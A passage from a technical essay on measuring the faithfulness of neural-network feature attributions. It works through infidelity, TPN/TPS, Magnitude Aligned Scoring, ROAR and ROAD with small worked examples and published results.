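where C(d, k) is the number of groups of that size. For the group of all features the formula divides by zero, and one can read the infinite weight as a requirement that completeness hold exactly. Infidelity therefore can't settle whether occlusion or baseline Shapley is better, because the choice of weights already contains the answer.

Squaring the errors also matters, because with absolute errors the product example has no single best answer. The three errors add up to 1 for (1, 1), (⅔, ⅔), (½, ½) and even (1, 0), which gives all the credit to one of two interchangeable features.

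### Experiments with infidelity

For images, Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels tells us little, because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. They removed random squares instead and fitted scores to those removals by least squares. On CIFAR-10, the fitted scores had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP, 15.99 for gradient times input and 16.03 for IG. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted scores were bound to do well, since they minimize infidelity. When the alterations followed the Shapley weights, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

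They also ran a small study with 16 people. Two networks had learned to tell birds from frogs in images made of a picture and a caption side by side. One network relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. The participants saw the attribution scores and had to say which half a network was using. They were right 88% of the time with scores fitted by least squares, 53% with IG and 47% with the gradient, where guessing would give 50%.

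The fitted scores had an unusual advantage in this study. The only alterations were removing the left half and removing the right half. The halves don't overlap, so the scores could match both output changes exactly. The participants' question was also about these two removals. The result is good evidence for choosing alterations that suit the question, but much weaker evidence that low infidelity helps people in general.

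Gevaert and colleagues used a version of infidelity that first multiplies each method's scores by the factor that gives the smallest error. In the product example, the scores of occlusion and IG both become (⅔, ⅔), with an error of 1/9. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their shares, and the measure doesn't allow adding a constant. In the three-feature linear example, with all seven groups weighted equally, (3, 2, 1) has an error of 0, while (103, 102, 101) has an error of about 0.55 even after the best rescaling. Of the measures discussed so far, this one comes closest to testing whether shares are proportional to output changes. Oddly, the factor can be negative, so reversing the sign of every score leaves the error unchanged, whereas a correlation would detect the reversal.

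The choice of measure can determine which attribution method ranks best. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight image datasets and found that most measures, including sensitivity-n and infidelity, correlated only weakly with one another. Results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images, did better than plain DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most measures, but did worse on most images of handwritten digits by almost every measure. Some of this disagreement may arise because networks behave erratically on images with missing pixels. Gevaert and colleagues advise users to run their own comparison for each application.

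Recent papers increasingly report several measures side by side. *NObSP* (2026), which introduces a way to decompose networks, still uses a faithfulness correlation for tabular data. It also says that no single measure is neutral across families of attribution methods. When image maps are too coarse to distinguish single pixels, it removes whole regions instead.

### Scores for groups and interactions

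The impossibility result concerns explanations with one number per feature, so an obvious response is to report more numbers. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied how much this helps by adding up the absolute errors over all groups of features. For some simple polynomials, such as the product of many features, they computed lower bounds on this total for any set of single-feature scores, and the bounds grew exponentially with the number of features.

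That growth comes largely from the number of groups, which doubles with each extra feature, and the average error per group can fall. Take a product of ten features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Removing any group changes the output by 1. If each feature scores 0.2, the errors add up to 251 over 1,023 groups, or about 0.25 per group. With 20 features that score 0.1 each, the total is 184,755, but the average falls to 0.18. The average error is small because most groups contain about half the features, so their scores add up to about 1. These scores again violate completeness, since they add up to 2, twice the actual change.

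Scoring groups of features can remove the error altogether. You et al. prove that this takes at most m groups for a polynomial with m terms. For x₁x₂ + x₃, one score for the pair {x₁, x₂} and another for x₃ are enough. Their method learns up to 20 groups for each input, runs the original network on each group separately, and outputs a weighted sum of the results. The group scores are exact for this combined model, which isn't the same function as the original network.

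For an existing model, one can calculate a separate term for every group. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that a wide range of removal-based methods, including occlusion and SHAP, amount to different summaries of such terms. With v(S) as in the definition of baseline Shapley (only the features in S have their input values), the term for S is

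m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

where the sum runs over all groups L contained in S, including the empty group and S itself. For two features,

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This is the part of the output that neither feature produces alone. In the product example it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and all the other terms are 0. For x₁² + x₂ at (1, 1) it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction.

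Removing a group deletes every term that involves at least one of its members. In the product example, all three removals delete the same term, whose value is 1, so the predicted change is correctly 1 each time. The standard methods disagree because they divide the terms differently. Occlusion gives each feature the full value of every term that involves it, while baseline Shapley splits each term's value equally among its features. For x₁x₂, occlusion gives (1, 1) and baseline Shapley gives (½, ½).

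The difficulty is that a model with d features has 2ᵈ terms, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for 20 and over a billion for 30. There is one term for each output v(S), so the full decomposition is no shorter than a list of the results of every possible removal. Stopping at pairs leaves 20 single-feature terms and 190 pairs for a model with 20 features, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels still has about 50 million pairs. Predictions that stop at pairs are also exact only if no three or more features interact.

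Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, propose a method called Archipelago. To test whether two features interact, it sets all the other features to their input values and then to their baseline values, instead of trying every combination of the two. The number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of features rather than exponentially. Archipelago then merges interacting pairs that share a feature into larger groups, and scores each group by how much the output changes when the group is added to the baseline. The shortcut relies on the assumption that mixtures of input and baseline values create no special interactions among more than three features.

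Tsang and colleagues score the whole group because an interaction term on its own is easy to misread. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted sentiment of a review by 2, and together they lower it by 3. The interaction term is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, which could make the pair look like praise. Archipelago gives the pair its total effect, −3.

Merging keeps the explanation short but can hide detail. If x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, all three share one group and one score. In a network where most features interact with some other feature, the groups may merge until only one remains. Its score is then the total change in output, which is not divided among the features.

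## Equal shares of attribution for equal output changes

Another response to the impossibility result is to keep one score per feature but weaken the requirement on the scores. Sensitivity-n requires a group's scores to predict how the output changes when the group is removed. Wang and colleagues require only that removing either of two groups with equal attribution mass (the sum of a group's scores) changes the output by the same amount. Their 2020 paper applies this idea to image classifiers.

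### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and colleagues use two terms from logic to distinguish two meanings of "important." A condition is necessary for a statement if the statement is false without it, and sufficient if it makes the statement true by itself. By analogy, a feature is necessary to the extent that removing it from the input lowers the output, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to the baseline raises the output.

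Their example is the model max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The model ignores the third feature, x₃. Removing x₁ alone or x₂ alone leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary. Adding either one to the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, so each is sufficient. With min(x₁, x₂), each would be necessary but neither would be sufficient.

The difference matters to someone debugging a model. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to associate stop signs with their poles. If the pole is necessary, the network will miss signs that aren't on poles. If it is sufficient, the network may detect a stop sign wherever there is a pole, an error they consider less dangerous.

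The usual test removes features from the highest score to the lowest, and it measures only necessity. Wang and colleagues show what it misses with three made-up attributions for the max model. The table also includes the reverse test, which adds features to the baseline in the same order.

| Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Outputs while removing features | Outputs while adding features |
|---|---|---|
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
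| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Removing features gives the same result for the first two rows, even though the scores in the first row rank the unused feature highest. Adding features gives different results for those two rows but the same result for the last two.

Wang and colleagues therefore use both tests. Necessity Ordering averages the output above the baseline output as one removes features, and lower is better. Sufficiency Ordering averages the output as one adds features, and higher is better. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of evaluation measures, classifies Necessity Ordering as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features with high scores, and Sufficiency Ordering as a check for false negatives.

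Both measures skip features whose scores are zero or negative. In the second row x₂ scores zero, so it stays in place, the output never falls, and Necessity Ordering is 1, compared with 3/4 for the first row. The first row therefore gets the better value even though it ranks the unused feature first, a false positive that the measure should penalize.

### From ratios to equal shares

To make the sizes of the scores count as well as their order, Wang and colleagues start from a strong condition. For any two groups of features S and T,

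Δ(S) / Δ(T) = mass(S) / mass(T)

where Δ(S) is again the output change from removing S. If T contains all the features, the condition says that each group's share of the total output change must equal its share of the mass. One could then rescale the scores to be complete, and they would satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. Interactions make that impossible.

The paper defines R as the output that remains after a removal, but it states the ratio condition as if R were the output change. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), removing x₁ leaves an output of 1 and removing x₂ leaves 2, so the remaining outputs have a ratio of 1 to 2. The correct scores have a ratio of 2 to 1, which matches the output changes of 2 and 1.

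This slip does not affect the measures themselves, because they compare only groups with equal mass. Both removals start from the same output, f(x), so if the outputs after removal are equal, the changes are equal too.

### How the measures work

Total Proportionality for Necessity (TPN) compares two ways of removing the same share of the mass:

1. Keep only the features with positive scores and add up those scores. All other features stay at their input values throughout.
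2. Choose a share k between 0 and 1. Starting from the highest score, remove features until a share k of the mass is gone, and record the output, T(k).
3. Restore the input and remove the same share starting from the lowest positive score. Record the output, B(k).
4. Take the gap between the two outputs, |T(k) − B(k)|, and average it over all k.
5. Divide by the original output f(x), and then by a penalty ratio r.

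As a formula,

TPN = 1 / (r · f(x)) · ∫₀¹ |T(k) − B(k)| dk

The best possible value is 0. In a photograph, ten pixels with high scores might have the same total attribution as a thousand with low scores. Removing either group should then lower the network's output by the same amount.

The penalty is meant for attributions that credit features the model doesn't need. Let f₋ be the output after removing every feature with a positive score. Then

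r = min( f(x′) / f₋, 1 )

If that removal lowers the output to the baseline output, r is 1 and TPN doesn't change. If the output stays higher, r is below 1 and TPN rises.

Total Proportionality for Sufficiency (TPS) instead starts from the baseline and adds features, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up. Its penalty ratio is the output after adding every feature with a positive score, divided by f(x). This ratio also can't exceed 1.

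The two penalties differ greatly in strength. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.99 and a black image 0.001. If removing all the positively scored pixels from the photograph lowers its probability to 0.01, r is 0.1 and TPN becomes ten times as large, even though the removal eliminated almost all of the output. If adding the same pixels to the black image raises its probability to 0.98, which is also off by about 0.01, TPS rises by only 1%.

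### A model with three features

Consider f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 4, and x₁ has twice the effect of each of the other features. (The penalty ratio would be 0/0 here, so take it as 1.)

The correct scores (2, 1, 1) pass. Removing x₁, which has half of the attribution mass, leaves an output of 2. Removing the lowest-scoring features, x₃ and x₂, which together have the other half, also leaves 2.

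Equal scores of (1, 1, 1) fail if one breaks ties by index, which ranks x₁ first and x₃ last. At k = 1/3, removing x₁ leaves an output of 2 and removing x₃ leaves an output of 3, a gap of 1. The gap at k = 2/3 is also 1.

But scores of (3, 2, 1) also pass. Removing x₁ or removing x₃ and x₂ again takes away half of the mass, and either removal leaves an output of 2. No other share below 1 can be reached exactly both by removing features from the highest score down and by removing them from the lowest score up. So the attribution gets a perfect result at every share where a comparison is possible, even though x₂ and x₃ matter equally and x₂ has twice the score. Scores of (101, 100, 1) would pass in the same way.

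The definition requires the two groups to have exactly equal mass, and it gives no rule for the shares in between. A natural choice is to join the known outputs with straight lines, as in the last column of this table.

| Scores | Order, highest first | Shares below 1 reached from both ends | Gap at those shares | TPN with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
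| (3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1, 1) | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 0.17 |
| (1, 1, 1) | x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 0 |

With the straight lines, (3, 2, 1) does not get a perfect result, but the last row still does. That row has the same equal scores as the row above it and differs only in tie-breaking. Both sequences remove x₁ second because it is in the middle of the order, so its larger effect never produces a gap. Scores of (1, 1.001, 0.999) give the same order without ties and nearly the same result, with a TPN of about 0.0005.

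The missing shares matter much less in a photograph, because it has thousands of pixels with small scores. The second problem remains, because TPN is still computed from only two of an enormous number of possible sequences of groups. A low TPN is therefore consistent with proportional scores but doesn't prove that the scores are proportional.

TPN detects some errors that the correlation used to test sensitivity-n misses. For 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the scores (103, 102, 101) correlate perfectly with the output changes for groups of equal size. If straight lines join the known outputs, these scores have a TPN of about 0.22, while the correct scores (3, 2, 1) have a TPN of 0.

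### The link to sensitivity-n

Suppose that at some share k, the group from the top has n₁ features and the group from the bottom has n₂. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap at k is zero if the scores satisfy sensitivity-n for both sizes. Removing either group then changes the output by exactly that group's mass, and the two masses are equal by construction.

They note that the converse fails. The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is an example. Removing either feature leaves an output of 0, so any equal scores get a TPN of 0. This includes (1, 1) and (½, ½), although neither matches the output change for every removal. TPN depends only on each feature's share of the attribution, which is half in both cases.

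Wang and colleagues also present their measures as an improvement on sensitivity-n because a method either satisfies that condition or doesn't, whereas TPN and TPS are numbers that can be compared between methods. The condition as stated is pass-or-fail, but Ancona and colleagues had already used correlations to measure how closely a method meets it. The more important difference is that Ancona and colleagues drew random groups of a fixed size, while TPN and TPS use the ranking to choose groups that may differ greatly in size. Only groups of different sizes allow a comparison of a few high-scoring pixels with many low-scoring ones, which directly tests whether the sizes of the scores mean anything.

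### Credit for an unused feature

The penalty fails in the very case that motivates it. Take a version of the max model with a baseline output above zero,

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · max(x₁, x₂)

at (1, 1, 1), and suppose an attribution gives all the credit to the unused feature x₃. Only x₃ has a positive score, so removing from the top and removing from the bottom both mean removing x₃. The output stays at 1 each time and the gap is 0. The penalty ratio is 0.1/1 = 0.1, but dividing 0 by 0.1 still gives 0. TPN is perfect, and so is TPS, since adding x₃ to the baseline leaves the output at 0.1 in both sequences.

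The penalty would have to be added to the gap to catch this, because multiplying a gap of zero leaves it at zero. On real photographs the gap is rarely exactly zero, so a multiplied penalty will usually have some effect. But an attribution that highlights irrelevant background also tends to produce small gaps, because removing background in any order changes the output little. The final TPN then depends on how far the large penalty offsets the small gaps.

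### When the two measures coincide

TPN and TPS are equal whenever every feature has a positive score, even though they are meant to measure different things. Removing the top 30% of the attribution mass from a photograph produces the same picture as adding the bottom 70% to the baseline image. The TPN gap at a share of 30% therefore equals the TPS gap at 70%, and the averages over all shares are the same. Both penalty ratios are 1 in this case, because removing every feature produces the baseline and adding every feature produces the input.

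Any difference between the two measures must then come from the features with zero or negative scores, which TPN keeps at their input values and TPS keeps at the baseline. This difference in context may well matter for methods that give many pixels negative scores. But it is narrower than the contrast between necessary and sufficient features in the max model, and it doesn't extend to the ordering measures, which always start with the highest scores and so produce different images.

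### Seven methods on 9,600 photographs

Wang and colleagues computed all four measures on 9,600 ImageNet photographs using VGG16, a standard image classifier. They compared gradient times input (which they call "saliency map"), IG, DeepLIFT and one version of LRP with three other methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the rectified linear units. GradCAM scores the coarse regions in the network's last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the image's size.

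| Measure | Methods that did relatively well |
|---|---|
| Necessity Ordering | DeepLIFT |
| Sufficiency Ordering | GradCAM |
| TPN | Gradient times input, IG, SmoothGrad |
| TPS | LRP, Guided Backpropagation |

No method was best on everything, and Wang and colleagues describe the advantages in TPN and TPS as slight. In their workshop slides, they also recommend DeepLIFT for TPS and LRP for Sufficiency Ordering, but they don't in the text of the paper. Recommendations can easily differ when the methods are this close.

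IG and DeepLIFT had better Necessity Ordering than gradient times input, but they weren't clearly more proportional. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because completeness fixes only the sum of all the scores, so any smaller share of the total attribution can accompany any output change. GradCAM was the best method for Sufficiency Ordering but did poorly on TPS. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because enlarging GradCAM's coarse map doesn't guarantee proportional scores for single pixels.

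These results are a weak basis for choosing a method. They come from one network, and Wang and colleagues don't test whether a different replacement for removed pixels would change the comparison. The measures also ignore the size of negative scores. In the loan example, changing the score for debt from −0.05 to −5 would not change TPN or TPS, although it would make debt look like the main factor in the decision.

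Wang and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about single images. For a photograph of a woman with a dog, they ask whether the network uses the woman to predict "dog". SmoothGrad's scores are weaker around the woman than around the dog. Since SmoothGrad did well on TPN, Wang and colleagues take its scores as proportional to actual necessity and infer that the woman is less necessary than the dog. They may be right, but a slightly better TPN is not enough evidence for that conclusion, as the scores (3, 2, 1) showed. Removing the woman from the picture and running the network again would be a simpler test.

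### Later measures of size

Other researchers repeated the complaint that led to TPN and TPS. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) object that two common removal tests use only the ranking of the scores, although a map can look very different while its ranking stays the same. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating* (2023) makes the same point and proposes two measures that use the values of the scores. One is called "completeness", but it concerns how many of the predictive features a map reveals and is unrelated to the sum of the scores.

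TPN and TPS seem to have attracted little use and no published criticism. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) also observed that existing tests ignore the sizes of scores, but they didn't cite the 2020 paper. Their requirement, which they call "proportional sensitivity", is that a feature's score should be directly proportional to the change it causes in the output.

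Their measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), follows a single sequence. The insertion version adds pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest-scored. At each step, it takes the share of the output recovered so far and subtracts the gap between that share and the share of the total score used so far. It then averages the results over the steps, and a higher average is better. The deletion version removes pixels and adds the gap, so lower is better. MAS uses the absolute size of each score, so negative scores count towards the total, but their sign has no effect.

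MAS differs from TPN mainly in that it compares shares of score with shares of output, whereas TPN compares two outputs with each other. This lets MAS detect errors that TPN misses. On 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the insertion version of MAS gives 0.58 to the correct scores (2, 1, 1) and 0.56 to (3, 2, 1). It gives 0.50, 0.44 or 0.33 to (1, 1, 1), depending on whether tie-breaking puts x₁ first, second or last.

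In tests on two image datasets, Walker and colleagues added a constant, between 5 and 50% of the largest score, to every pixel's score. The rank-based measures didn't change, while MAS changed by 20 to 28%. They also compared two maps of a warplane, from Guided Backpropagation and a variant of IG. Without the gap penalty, the IG variant scored slightly higher (0.992 against 0.975). But its gap was larger (0.183 against 0.067), so Guided Backpropagation scored higher on MAS (0.908 against 0.809).

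Walker and colleagues regard this as the expected order because the Guided Backpropagation map has less visual noise, which is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from Guided Backpropagation's good TPS because earlier work had found that it does badly on sanity checks, which test whether a method's maps depend on the model.

*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new form of IG, still reports both versions of MAS, but only for images where the classifier is more confident about the original than about the blurred reference. It treats the results as measures of how well the sizes of the attribution scores align with the classifier's response.

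Following only one sequence causes problems when features can replace each other. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), adding x₁ alone recovers the whole output, so the insertion version favors giving x₁ the whole score. It gives 0.75 to (1, 0) and only 0.50 to (½, ½), although the two features play identical roles. TPN gives (½, ½) a perfect 0 because removing either feature has the same effect, but it doesn't account for the fact that removing half of the mass leaves the output unchanged.

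## Whether proportionality can be checked without a known correct answer

TPN, MAS, infidelity and the correlation behind sensitivity-n all compare attribution scores with the model's own outputs, so none of them requires a list of correct scores. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to a model, we would not need to estimate it.

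One can argue that proportionality can still be checked, because anyone with access to a model can run it on any input. The effect of a feature is the change in output when it is removed, and proportional scores match these effects, so it is enough to measure the effects and compare them with the scores. For the loan applicant, this would mean running the bank's model once with the reference applicant's income and once with the reference applicant's debt. If the scores are proportional, changing the income should move the output five times as far as changing the debt, and in the opposite direction.

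Two people who run the same model on the same input get the same number, so the outputs can't be disputed. It is easier to dispute the argument's assumption that the change in output after removing a feature is the effect of that feature.

### The replacement value

For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₂ lowers it by 1. With baseline (0.5, 0), each removal lowers the output by 1. Scores of (2, 1) are therefore proportional to the effects with the first baseline, but overstate x₁ relative to x₂ by a factor of two with the second. For a baseline (x′₁, x′₂), the effects are 2(1 − x′₁) and 1 − x′₂, so a suitable baseline can produce any ratio. The model is linear, so this dependence on the baseline doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks.

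Integrated gradients (IG) with baseline (0.5, 0) gives scores of (1, 1), which match the changes in output when each feature is replaced with its value in that baseline. A mismatch between scores and effects may therefore mean only that the method and the test use different baselines.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied how the baseline affects Deletion, the common test that removes pixels from the highest score downwards and tracks the output. For linear models, they prove that gradient times input, IG and occlusion are optimal when removal sets a feature to zero. When removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. (Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so this second result seems to need a test that counts the size of the change and not only a fall.)

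The two removals are different changes to the input, so Picard and colleagues go too far in saying that a linear model "contradicts itself" by designating different methods as optimal. In the earlier investment model too, setting features to zero can rank them differently from adding a little to them, and both rankings can be correct. There is a contradiction only if one expects the same ranking for both changes.

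The question a baseline corresponds to is harder to identify with deep networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a standard classifier, ResNet50. Their baselines included noise, single colours, shuffled patches and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies. They found that the ranking of the methods under Deletion depended heavily on the baseline, and warned that someone could pick a baseline to favour a particular method.

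### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If a network was trained only on intact photographs, blacking out parts of an image may lower its output because of the black patches themselves rather than what they cover.

Picard and colleagues looked for a baseline without this problem. They measured how far each baseline lowered the network's class scores, to gauge how much information it removed. They also measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation, to gauge how unnatural the image was. No baseline did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also pushed images further from real ones. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted a class for an image consisting only of the baseline. Filling the gaps with a generative model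 didn't solve the problem either.

Insertion, which starts from the baseline image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, gave much more stable rankings than Deletion. But 80% of its score came from images far from real ones, whereas 80% of Deletion's score came from fairly normal images. Picard and colleagues suspect that Insertion mainly favours methods that make the image look normal again in few steps, whichever baseline is used. If so, Insertion's stability isn't a reason to trust it.

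One proposal is to generate a baseline image on which the network's last hidden layer is close to zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and staying close to real images. But the baseline depends on the network, so a comparison of two networks would remove information differently for each.

A different approach is to choose replacement values that fit the rest of the input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare this conditional rule with fixed baseline values and with values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features. They prove a bound for two models that agree on all realistic inputs. If a share q of the altered inputs is realistic, the two models' average outputs after a removal differ by at most

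2B(1 − q)

where B is the largest size an output can have. With B = 1 and q = 0.95, the difference is at most 0.1. If none of the altered inputs is realistic, the bound is 2, which permits any difference.

If two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, a model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ give the same output on every real input. But at (1, 1), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Under the conditional rule, removing x₁ changes neither output, because x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1.

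Lin and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable for models with equal predictions on all realistic inputs to get equal attributions. This requirement also makes tampering harder. They cite earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, and other work that uncovered such features with conditional removal. But no one can tell which of two features a model uses from inputs in which the two always match. Finding out requires running the model on unnatural inputs, where it may behave oddly.

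### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues keep the altered images but train a new network on them, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Their procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
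4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

They repeat the training five times for each setting, because training involves chance. One experiment shows why they consider retraining necessary. ResNet50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall was therefore due to the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not to a lack of information in the remaining pixels.

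In the main experiments, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods did far better, one averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the input and the other taking the variance of the gradients across those copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one whose scores are under test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and that if it doesn't, the pixels may have been either uninformative or redundant. Redundancy matters a great deal for proportionality. If features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and the model returns x₁, scores of (1, 0) correctly describe what the model does. But a new model trained without x₁ can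 use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct scores would look worthless under ROAR.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, they say, it tests which features are informative in the data, not which ones a given model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that are responsible for the label from features that influence a model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

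Hooker and colleagues' demonstration in support of ROAR illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but the accuracy of the models retrained under ROAR did not fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining scored a completely wrong ranking as good.

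But all 16 features also contained a shared noise term. A least-squares model will generally give weight to the 12 features without a signal because it can use them to subtract this noise from the other four, so removing them changes the original model's output. A new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. Although the ranking was wrong about the data, it was not completely wrong about the model, which is what feature attribution is meant to explain.

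### Filling in removed pixels

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good attribution method highlights the object. Removing the object leaves a grey patch in its place. A new network can learn to look for the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad result.

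They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and A the altered image. Mutual information, I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Then

I(A; C) = I(A; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | A)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. A fair test would measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask reveals by itself. If one can recover the mask from the altered image, as when a fixed grey replaces the removed pixels, the last term is zero and does not offset the second.

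The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks and no pixel values reached nearly 80% accuracy with one version of IG, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed pixels hard to spot. They fill each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the filled-in value is 0.5 before the noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

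They then ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled in from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores removed first or lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest scores removed first or lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, highest scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
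| With or without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, changing the order of removal was enough to make the rankings unrelated. Filling in the pixels produced much better agreement. It also made retraining nearly irrelevant, so Rong and colleagues drop that step and call the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. Without retraining, ROAD tests the original network, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

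Agreement between tests doesn't prove they are right, since they may share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested for a shared bias by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Another filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

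This seems to happen because blurred maps remove whole patches. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels on CIFAR-10, so most of the picture can be recovered when the removed pixels are scattered. Song and colleagues confirmed the effect of patches using masks that involve no attribution. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy with half the pixels removed at random, but only 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed.

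Song and colleagues also give a small proof that a map can lose all its information about a model and get a better ROAR result. Let two features be independent coin tosses, and let the label equal x₁. Suppose each map gives the higher score to whichever feature its model relies on, which is x₁ half the time. ROAR then removes x₁ only half the time, so the label can often still be predicted. If every map is replaced with one that always scores x₁ higher, the maps contain no information about the model, but ROAR always removes x₁ and accuracy drops to chance.

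Proportionality poses an additional problem because ROAR and ROAD use only the ranking of the scores, so neither can detect a feature with ten times the score it should have. Blurring the scores changes each pixel's share of the total, and if the original shares were correct, these tests could count the distortion as an improvement. One could combine ROAD's way of filling in pixels with a measure that uses the sizes of the scores, such as infidelity, but the results would still depend on how one fills in the missing pixels.

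### Tests that a method passes by construction

Comparing scores with the effects of removals can also be circular. Occlusion scores are the output changes from single removals, so they match those changes perfectly whatever the model does. Every complete method passes a test of completeness, and exact Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity under a suitable weighting of the removals. These results don't show that one method is better than another, because the choice of test guarantees them.

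*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimizes Insertion and Deletion scores. The experiments alter the image in two different ways and measure how the scores vary between them. This is a sensible precaution, because good scores with the alteration used for the optimization would show only that the optimization had worked.

More generally, one can compute the scores from some output changes and test them on others, just as one tests a statistical model on data it wasn't fitted to. Occlusion scores can fail a test that removes features in pairs, as the product x₁x₂ showed. Testing this way avoids circularity, but only if one gives up the idea that removing a feature by itself shows its whole effect.

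Someone who accepts single removals as the complete correct answer can report the occlusion scores and has no need to test other methods for accuracy. But occlusion takes one run per word, which requires a lot of compute for a long text and a large language model. The remaining question is whether a method that needs less compute comes close enough to the occlusion scores.

### Leave-one-out as the reference

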